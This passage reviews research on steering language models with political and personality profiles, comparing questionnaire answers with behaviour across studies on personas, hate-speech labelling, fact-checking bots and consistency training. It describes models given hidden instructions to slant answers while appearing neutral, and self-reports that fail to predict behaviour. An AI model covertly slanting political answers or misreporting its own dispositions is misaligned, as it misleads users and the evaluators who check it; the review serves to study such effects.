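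A lean in survey answers was therefore not enough to shift participants' views in three minutes. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the steered condition was strong because it instructed the model to argue for a position on the same proposal the participant was about to judge. An assistant with a broad conservative profile and no instruction to persuade falls somewhere between the two conditions, and the experiment doesn't show where.

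Participants saw an ordinary chat box in both cases and, like the café owner, didn't know whether the model was steered. They were swayed less when the model argued against their own party, but this result needs to be replicated because the researchers had expected no difference and their pilot results had gone in the opposite direction.

The researchers asked for opinions immediately after each chat. The effects of political advertisements often fade within days or weeks, and the effect of a chat might too. But people see an advertisement a few times, whereas they may consult the same assistant every day, so results from one conversation could understate the effect of long use as easily as overstate it.

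## When questionnaire answers and behaviour disagree

Training models to rate conformity low changed their survey answers but not their moral verdicts. This is one of four patterns that steering can produce in questionnaire answers and behaviour. Behaviour here means any output other than a questionnaire answer, such as an essay, advice or a move in a game. The table applies the four patterns to the economically conservative profile.

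| Survey item on a $15 minimum wage | Advice to the café owner | What the steering probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to "disagree" | Moves toward lower pay | Something both tasks depend on, or each task separately |
| Moves to "disagree" | Stays the same | How the model answers surveys or describes itself |
| Stays the same | Moves toward lower pay | The model's advice, in a way the survey misses |
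| Moves to "disagree" | Moves toward higher pay | Different things in the two tasks |

Even when a model's questionnaire answers and behaviour change together, the model may not have acquired a single underlying value. A persona prompt stays in place during both tasks, so the model could follow it separately in each, without any link between its survey answers and its advice.

If steering changes a model's behaviour but not its questionnaire answers, a developer who checks only the questionnaire will miss the change. This can happen because the unsteered model already scores near the end of the questionnaire's scale, which leaves little room for a shift. A model's self-description can also be out of date. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), after fine-tuning had greatly changed a Llama model, its description of itself still partly matched the version from before the training.

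One method can produce several of these patterns. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published steering vectors for three kinds of behaviour in two models. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both multiple-choice answers and open text. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but none in open text, and the sycophancy vector did the reverse. A developer who picked vectors by their multiple-choice results would have kept the refusal vector and thrown out the sycophancy vector.

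### The Personality Illusion

The most detailed evidence that a profile can change only a model's questionnaire answers comes from personality research. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One questionnaire covered the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and another covered self-regulation, roughly self-control in pursuit of goals.

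The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, they chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, and a bad card cost points and ended the game.
- In a word-association test, they assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, such as Black and White.
- In an honesty test, they answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice.
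- In a conformity test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma with yes or no, then saw a user argue for the opposite answer. The researchers recorded whether they switched.

The researchers first checked whether the traits predicted behaviour in models with no assigned personality. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some large models did better when the researchers counted every link, significant or not. GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68% of cases and Qwen3 235B in 82%, although only the second figure was clearly above chance.

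They then added personas such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", using three styles of prompt. To compare the effects, they tried to predict from a model's scores whether a persona had been present:

**log-odds of a persona = constant + β × standardised score + other terms**

For agreeableness, self-reported on a questionnaire, β was 3.95, so each extra standard deviation multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52. For sycophancy, measured by a conformity test, β was 0.03 and not significant, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. β measures how well a score predicts the persona, not how far the persona moved the score. The first figure also comes from an analysis with all six traits and the second from one with sycophancy alone, so their ratio has no useful meaning.

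The other prompt styles complicate the main result, because the effect on sycophancy was significant in one of them. Across the three styles, β ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy, with only the highest sycophancy value significant. A self-regulation persona raised self-reported self-regulation (β between 2.2 and 2.9) but had no significant effect on the card game in any style. The lay summary for the 2026 conference version of *The Personality Illusion* describes the effect on behaviour as "much weaker" than the effect on self-description, which is fair given that the results include one modest effect on behaviour.

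### Was behaviour measured well?

The card game is a poor test of self-control. Its prompt sets the goal of maximising points, so a disciplined, goal-oriented player should work out the best number of cards, which could be higher or lower than the unsteered model's choice. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the persona had no effect.

The conformity test is better, but the persona description doesn't mention giving way in an argument. A compassionate character might hold firm on a dilemma where somebody could get hurt. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviours. If agreeableness and sycophancy were linked that strongly, a persona that raised agreeableness by two standard deviations should raise sycophancy by about 0.4 standard deviations. The test detected an effect of roughly that size under one prompt style, so the near-zero results under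 the other two are evidence against such a link. Pooling 12 models could still hide opposite effects in different models.

The larger objection is that personality traits are different from political positions. An economic profile states positions, and an essay on the minimum wage takes a position on the same subject, whereas agreeableness doesn't imply an answer to a moral dilemma. Political positions in multiple-choice answers and open text correlated at 0.58 in open-weight models, which suggests a closer link than personality research finds, although that figure doesn't measure the effect of a profile. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Aren't Human* that models' responses to personality tests don't fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. If they are right, Han's models had no personality trait that could have carried over into behaviour.

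Personality steering, too, can change more than questionnaire answers. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), narrow fine-tuning changed both scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy and moral decisions. This doesn't contradict Han's result, because it involved fine-tuning rather than prompting, but it shows that the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour isn't a fixed property of language models.

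### Questions about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the first objection in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They replaced general statements about being cautious with statements about the task, such as intending to turn over cards carefully in this game. They gave 11 models the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones, and repeated the two-conversation version with 30 personas. The table shows the correlation between answers and behaviour.

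| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Specific questions predicted behaviour better than Big Five traits, the best of which had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 with behaviour on the first three tasks, even in the same conversation. But part of the improvement came from the questionnaire influencing the task. Its items described a way of behaving, and models tended to adopt whatever behaviour they had just evaluated. With sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared once the model could no longer see its earlier answers. Researchers who give a steered model a questionnaire and then ask for an essay in the same conversation are therefore also steering it with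 the questionnaire.

On implicit bias, models' answers and behaviour went in opposite directions. Models that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias produced more stereotyped pairings. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that reports a stronger intention to avoid bias will behave with less of it. This is a correlation across runs, so it doesn't show that steering a model toward fairness would make it more biased.

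Personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but they did not create a link between self-description and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked one. However, the personas varied in job, background and personality, and nobody had written them to make a model more honest or less sycophantic, so they are a weaker test of a targeted profile than Han's agreeable character.

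### Left-wing and right-wing personas

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) come closer to political steering in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave seven open models demographic personas, including a left-wing and a right-wing one, and measured Schwartz values in two ways. The first was the usual questionnaire, in 40-item and 21-item versions. The second used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five ready-made replies. Human raters had already identified which values the replies reflected, and the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply.

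They then compared each shift with how that group's values differ from other people's in the European Social Survey. A similarity of 1 means the model's shift was in the same direction as the human difference, and −1 means it was in the opposite direction.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | 21-item questionnaire | Replies to requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
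| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Average of all eight personas | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Both political personas shifted the models' questionnaire answers in the intended direction. The left-wing persona also shifted their replies as intended, but the right-wing persona shifted them in the opposite direction.

Song and colleagues treat the shifts in replies as incoherent, but giving a model any persona at all may change which replies are probable, and that shared effect could outweigh the political one. Left-wing and right-wing people presumably differ from the average in roughly opposite ways, so if the right-wing persona moved the replies away from right-wing values, it probably moved them in much the same direction as the left-wing persona did. The male and female personas show the same pattern. Subtracting the right-wing shift from the left-wing shift would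 cancel whatever the two have in common and show whether a political difference remains.

In questionnaire answers, personas also exaggerated the differences between the human groups. Relative to the spread of values in each profile, they moved the answers more than three times as far as the groups differ. The main limitation is that the models scored replies somebody else had written, and they might have shown their politics differently in their own words.

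### Stated and revealed preferences

A model's questionnaire answers and behaviour sometimes disagree even before anyone steers it. Researchers call the values a model endorses in the abstract its stated preferences, and those implied by its choices in particular situations its revealed preferences. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared the two in seven unsteered models, using 56 Schwartz values in 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States. They first asked each model whether it agreed with a value, then had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that didn't.

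The answers mismatched in 14% to 19% of about 7,400 pairs. Models agreed with 70% to 80% of the values. If a model agreed 75% of the time in both tasks and its answers were otherwise unrelated, 37.5% of the pairs would mismatch, about twice the highest observed rate. The researchers describe the gaps as substantial, partly because their main alignment score was as low as 0.18 for GPT-3.5, but that score counts only matches and misses on the rarer "disagree" answers.

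Some mismatches may not be inconsistencies. In one example, a model rejected "social power" at work, then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. A manager could do all of that without wanting power over anyone. For a study of steering, the relevant number is how much adding the profile changes the mismatch rate.

The answer options a test offers can matter more than which model is tested. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, by choosing between them in pairs. They built a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

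When models had to pick a side in both parts, agreement between the two parts varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A forced choice counts a faint preference for privacy over creativity the same as a strong one, so removing faint preferences bases the ranking on stronger ones.

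When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, correlations instead fell to around zero or below for many models, because some of them almost never picked a side and their rankings depended on a handful of choices. A low correlation in this version mostly means that the models revealed too few preferences to rank, not that they acted against their values.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by steering each model with its own stated ranking of values, which they put in the system prompt before repeating the forced-choice dilemmas. Two small models, Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly, but many others, including all the Claude models, matched their stated values less well than before. Earlier work that the researchers cite improved the match by about 23% with three values and only 4% with six, so 16 may be too many to apply. The prompt also imposed a strict order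 on values that the models had often declined to rank.

These dilemmas still test only a model's stated choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models had similar task preferences. Repeating that experiment with opposite profiles would test more strictly whether steering changes choices.

### Four explanations and how to test them

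An unreliable questionnaire is the simplest explanation. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a question or reordering the options changes trait scores, and in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reminding models that they were taking a political test moved most runs slightly toward the centre. To test this explanation, researchers can repeat both measures, estimate their reliability, and calculate the highest correlation that the noise allows:

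**highest possible correlation = √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of behaviour measure)**

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' answers to 300 questions with people's ratings of their replies to ordinary requests. The questions were written for language models and covered habits such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, the two measures had reliabilities of about 0.94 and 0.62, so the correlation between them could have reached 0.76, but it was −0.14. The average correlation across five traits was 0.09, and only wordiness showed much of a link (0.40). Measurement noise can't explain a gap that large, at least in comparisons between unsteered models.

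Contreras also found that models' descriptions of how responsive they were correlated more strongly with model judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). The difference was only just statistically significant, with 25 models. If it holds up, studies that rely on model judges could make self-descriptions look more accurate than human readers would find them.

A second explanation is that the questionnaire items have too little to do with the behaviour. Researchers can test this by asking the model about the behaviour itself in a separate conversation. Kocielnik's results support this explanation for honesty but not for sycophancy. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) instead derived realistic scenarios from the questionnaire's own statements. Across 25 models, self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly. With the economic profile, researchers could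 compare an essay on the $15 proposal with the café advice. If the shift in survey answers also appeared in the essay but not in the café advice, a plausible reason would be that the survey item is only loosely related to the advice.

Alternatively, the model may treat the profile as an instruction about how to describe itself. In that case, hiding what the questionnaire measures should make its answers reflect the profile less. Song and colleagues rewrote items to remove obvious trait words, replacing "is talkative", for example, with a description of someone who keeps conversations going. After the rewrite, the trait an item measured explained 24% of the variation in answers for personality, down from 49%, and 43% for values, down from 53%, though the change for values is less certain. These models had no persona, so the experiment still needs to be repeated with steered models.

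Another way to test this is to word the profile as actions. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same kinds of choices but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. A persona that preferred learning through conversation behaved fairly consistently across the stories, but one that preferred big-picture thinking did not. When the researchers took a persona that had carried over well and removed its action words but kept its psychological content, its consistency fell by 95%. Nie and colleagues' results with rewritten conformity sentences are consistent with this.

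More specific instructions are less useful for studying leakage. "Recommend the lowest legal wage" would carry over to the café better than "you believe in free markets", but only because it specifies that advice. A misread instruction also can't explain every gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Activation steering gives the model no instruction to misread, and the refusal vector still worked only on multiple-choice questions.

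The last explanation is that habits from training outweigh the profile. In Wang's games, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how much models read, talked and ran tests as the persona did. Models talked more in the disease story, read more documents in the computer story and ran more tests in the theft story, even though the extra talking and testing was often associated with worse results. Song and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions changed both their questionnaire answers and their probable replies, but in unrelated directions. Such training could give a model one set of defaults for surveys and another for ordinary requests.

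To test this, researchers could steer a model at several strengths and record its probabilities as well as its final choices. If the model's default outweighs the profile, weak steering should move the probabilities slightly in the intended direction, and stronger steering should eventually change the choice. If the model applies the profile only when describing itself, the probabilities should hardly move at any strength. Neither explanation predicts the result for Song's right-wing persona, which moved the replies in the opposite direction from the one intended.

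## Tasks in which steering weakens or disappears

Some tasks hardly respond to a profile. Graham and colleagues' partisan models, for example, kept their arithmetic scores and gave almost the same answers about jigsaw puzzles. One way to see why is to suppose that a profile adds a push to the model's log-odds for an answer:

**log-odds with the profile = log-odds without it + push**

Steering that lowers an answer's log-odds by 1 cuts its probability from 50% to 27% if the model was undecided, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% if it was nearly certain. A capable model is nearly certain that 30 × $15 is $450, so a profile that changes the café owner's wage advice can leave her payroll total unchanged. A fixed rubric can also limit steering. If a moderation rule counts any threat against a religious group as hateful, the profile can only affect posts that the rule doesn't clearly cover.

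The profile may have almost no effect on answers about unrelated subjects. In Timoneda's conversations, only Grok carried users' politics over from abortion to guns, and it did so almost entirely for strongly anti-abortion users. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), its answers to them averaged 3.08. Its averages for all other groups, including strongly pro-choice users, were between 4.5 and 5.3.

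Training can also make a model habitually neutral and so harder to steer. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts that began "Tell me about" and named a political topic, with hidden instructions to slant the answer left or right while appearing neutral. Claude Opus 4.7's left and right versions differed clearly on 99.4% of topics, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5.5. On 55.4% of topics, GPT-5.5's versions differed faintly or not at all, although it almost never refused or argued for the other side. The models were explicitly told to slant their answers, and the test doesn't show that training caused the difference between them, but it does show that the same instruction can have a strong effect on one model and very little on another.

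### Political personas and hate-speech scores

*Navigating the digital spectrum* compares how the same political personas affect eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on three tasks. On the Political Compass, the personas had a very large effect on the bigger models. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist.

In the second task, the models estimated the probability that a text was hate speech against a named group. The test set had 13,320 texts, half of them hateful, and covered ten groups, such as women, Muslims and white people. The researchers sampled 300 prompt versions for each model and persona. When the political role and persona wording varied, the average hate probability had a standard deviation of at most 0.13, and often much less.

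All of these effects were statistically significant, and even the weakest result for the political role had a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. But significance only shows that an effect is unlikely to be zero, and with this much data a shift of two percentage points can easily be significant. The largest standard deviation, 0.13, is not trivial, since roles one standard deviation above and below the mean would differ by 26 percentage points in their average hate probability.

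The results also include a much larger number, called intrinsic blur, which ranges from 0.20 to 0.37. It's tempting to compare this with the persona effect and conclude that personas account for a small share of the total. But the blur describes uncertainty about the label of a single text:

**spread of one yes-or-no label = √(p × (1 − p))**

If p is the probability of the label "hateful", the standard deviation for a single text is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.3 when p is 90%. The persona figure is the shift in the average over the whole test set. If the labels vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per text shrinks to about 0.01 in an average over 1,000 texts. A persona effect of 0.05 would then be five times the noise in the average, even though it looks small next to the variation in a single text. Standard deviations also don't add up to a total, even when they measure the same thing.

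In the third task, the models had to decide whether propositions on 30 debate topics were positive or negative toward their subjects. A proposal to abolish a tax, for example, is negative toward the tax, whatever the reader thinks of it. Strong political personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, or about three topics out of 30. The centrist persona lowered it by less than three points.

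The researchers suggest that a strong persona pulls the model toward its own view of the issue. If so, the persona did carry over into a task that asked only about the text. But left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas all lowered accuracy by similar amounts, which looks more like a general drop in performance than ideological bias. The test is also weak, because the published precision and recall imply that the best model without a persona was right about 69% of the time, and always answering "positive" would have scored 63%.

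### When opposite shifts cancel out

Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025), in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, found almost no effect. They had one small model label memes as hateful or harmless under 60 personas, 15 from each corner of the Political Compass. Agreement was 0.863 between personas from the same corner and 0.851 between personas from different corners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

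Explicit left and right labels made little difference on these memes. On a second dataset, from Twitter, the labelled personas agreed at about 0.85 with their own side and 0.81 with the other. The gap is still small, but it suggests that the choice of material matters.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same team, tested six models. Personas again barely changed overall accuracy on general hate speech. Qwen2.5 32B, for instance, scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. The researchers found a clear effect when they gave three of the models 688 hateful Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The table shows the share of these posts that two of the models labelled as hate speech.

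| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 8B, left persona | Llama 3.1 8B, right persona | Llama 3.1 70B, left persona | Llama 3.1 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With a left-wing persona, the small model flagged more attacks, whoever the target was. The large model and Qwen2.5 32B instead flagged more of the attacks on their persona's own side. On a test with equal numbers of attacks on left-wingers and right-wingers, the large model would flag 62% with a left-wing persona and 59% with a right-wing one. Those averages would hide a 20-point gap in one direction and a 13-point gap in the other.

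These posts were all hateful, so the experiment can't show whether personas also caused false alarms. The table compares the two personas only with each other, so it doesn't show how far either moved from the unsteered model. Still, the result changes how the hate-speech scores in *Navigating the digital spectrum* should be read, because that test averaged persona effects over ten groups, none of them political.

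Partisan training produced a milder version of the same pattern in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). The researchers continued the general training of RoBERTa, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, on left-leaning or right-leaning news articles or Reddit posts. They then trained each version on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation.

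On one hate-speech dataset, all the versions scored between 88.3% and 88.8% overall. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9% and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0%. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored slightly higher, at 86.9% to 86.2%. On misinformation, left-leaning versions were stricter toward right-leaning outlets and more lenient toward outlets such as CNN, and right-leaning versions did the opposite.

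These differences are much smaller than those for the political posts. One likely reason is that Feng and colleagues trained every version on the same correct labels, which work like a rubric and probably removed part of the lean. No such training counteracted the personas.

### Judging evidence by its conclusion

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's side. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes the classic experiment, in which people interpret data from a fictional study, which is about a skin cream for some of them and about gun control and crime for others.

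In an invented example, crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that banned handguns and in 45 of 50 cities that didn't, or 75% of the cities with a ban and 90% of those without. Someone who favours the ban may stop at the raw counts, which make it look effective, while someone who opposes it has a reason to work out the percentages. Being good with numbers doesn't necessarily prevent this bias, because people can also use that skill to rationalise the answer they wanted.

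The design suits steered models because the question has a correct answer, so researchers don't need a judge to decide what is neutral:

**slant = accuracy when the correct answer suits the profile − accuracy when it doesn't**

The skin-cream version would show whether the profile had damaged the model's arithmetic in general.

Fact-checking is a more practical test of how a model handles evidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers from GPT-5.1 and had 705 Americans use them to check political headlines. Each bot had a partisan persona and could search only outlets on its own side and fact-checking sites such as Snopes.

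Both bots were usually right. Across two experiments, the left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right-leaning bot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. This difference may come from the sources instead of the persona, since the bots differed in both. The fact-checking sites probably kept the bots accurate by supplying ready-made answers. The accuracy figures combine headlines that help Democrats with headlines that help Republicans, so a bot could have been lenient toward its own side without the figures showing it.

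Even a modest loss of accuracy matters here because people also believed the wrong verdicts. In the first experiment, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and a wrong verdict lowered it by 0.96.

Personas have a clearer effect when the question has no correct answer. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), partisan personas made models' support for political messages more polarised, particularly when the messages used persuasion techniques. But a model can support a message without misjudging the evidence for it.

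### Training a model to treat both sides alike

The main purpose of Phan and colleagues' study was to train slant out of a model. Their method, consistency training, has two objectives. The sentiment objective concerns wording and framing. The model answers "Tell me about" a topic, and a model judge places the answer between two reference texts, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The reward is a product:

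**reward = balance × helpfulness**

An answer scores 4 for balance at the midpoint and 1 at either extreme. It scores 3 for helpfulness if it is useful, 1 if it sits on the fence and 0 if the text is broken. The two scores are multiplied, so a balanced, useful answer earns 12 and a useful but fully slanted one earns 3. A balanced but evasive answer earns only 4, so the model can't get the full reward by dodging the question.

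The helpfulness objective rewards direct, substantive answers to requests such as "Tell me how good" or "Tell me how bad" a left-wing or right-wing position is. A model trained on it alone would learn to go along with whatever slant the user asked for, while one trained only on the sentiment objective would tend toward caution.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts for each objective and tested it on 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Sentiment consistency, a score for even treatment in wording and framing, rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. Helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

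The second measure has a misleading name because it averages the helpfulness of separate answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score the same as one that half-helped both. But the trained model also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which does compare the two sides.

A prompt was much less effective. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness raised its sentiment consistency by about 12 points but lowered its helpfulness consistency by about 12.

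Phan and colleagues report no tests on steered models. They used steered text only as reference points for the judge, and the model they trained had no assigned profile. Their results therefore don't show whether consistency training would remove the slant from a model fine-tuned on conservative economics, or whether the trained model would stay balanced under a persona prompt. The training might make balanced answers more certain and so harder to shift. But it also rewards the model for making a one-sided case when asked, which could make it more likely to follow a partisan instruction.

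### What a null result needs

A finding that steering doesn't carry over to a task is weak evidence unless the steering worked. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, it did not work on the smallest Gemma model. Under every persona, only about half of the model's questionnaire answers moved toward the assigned side, as expected by chance. We therefore can't tell from its hate-speech labels whether successful steering would affect that task.

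A persona can also shift a model's answers more on one axis than on the other. Excluding that smallest model's results, the authoritarian-left persona moved 74% of economic answers to the left but only 48% of social answers toward authority. If this persona had no effect on a task about policing, the likely reason would be that the model never became more authoritarian.

Researchers should also check for the persona in the same setting as the task, since a model may follow a persona in a questionnaire and drop it in a long conversation. The fact-checking experiments by He and colleagues did this well. Most participants recognised which way a bot leaned after using it, so its accuracy can't be explained by the persona failing to appear.

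The experiment also needs enough texts. For an 80% chance of detecting a given shift at the usual 5% significance level, a rough rule is:

**texts per version = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest shift that matters)²**

If essay scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a shift of 0.2 would matter, researchers need about 256 essays from each version of the model to detect it, and the essays should come from many different prompts. Researchers should also report a confidence interval for the shift. An estimate of 0.05 with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.15 rules out a shift of 0.2, while the same estimate with an interval from −0.4 to 0.5 is consistent with shifts that would matter in either direction.

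The measure has to be able to detect slant. The simplest test is to score texts known to be slanted, such as summaries from a model told to favour one party, and check whether the scores separate them from neutral texts. If they don't, a null result is weak evidence that the steering had no effect. The known examples should be as subtle as the slant being studied, since a judge that recognises a campaign speech may still miss a summary that is slanted only because it leaves out a relevant fact, such as a pay rise.

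The researchers also need to decide in advance what would count as slant. The card game failed on this point as a test of self-control. For political tasks, they should separately score the material that helps each side, so that opposite shifts can't cancel out.
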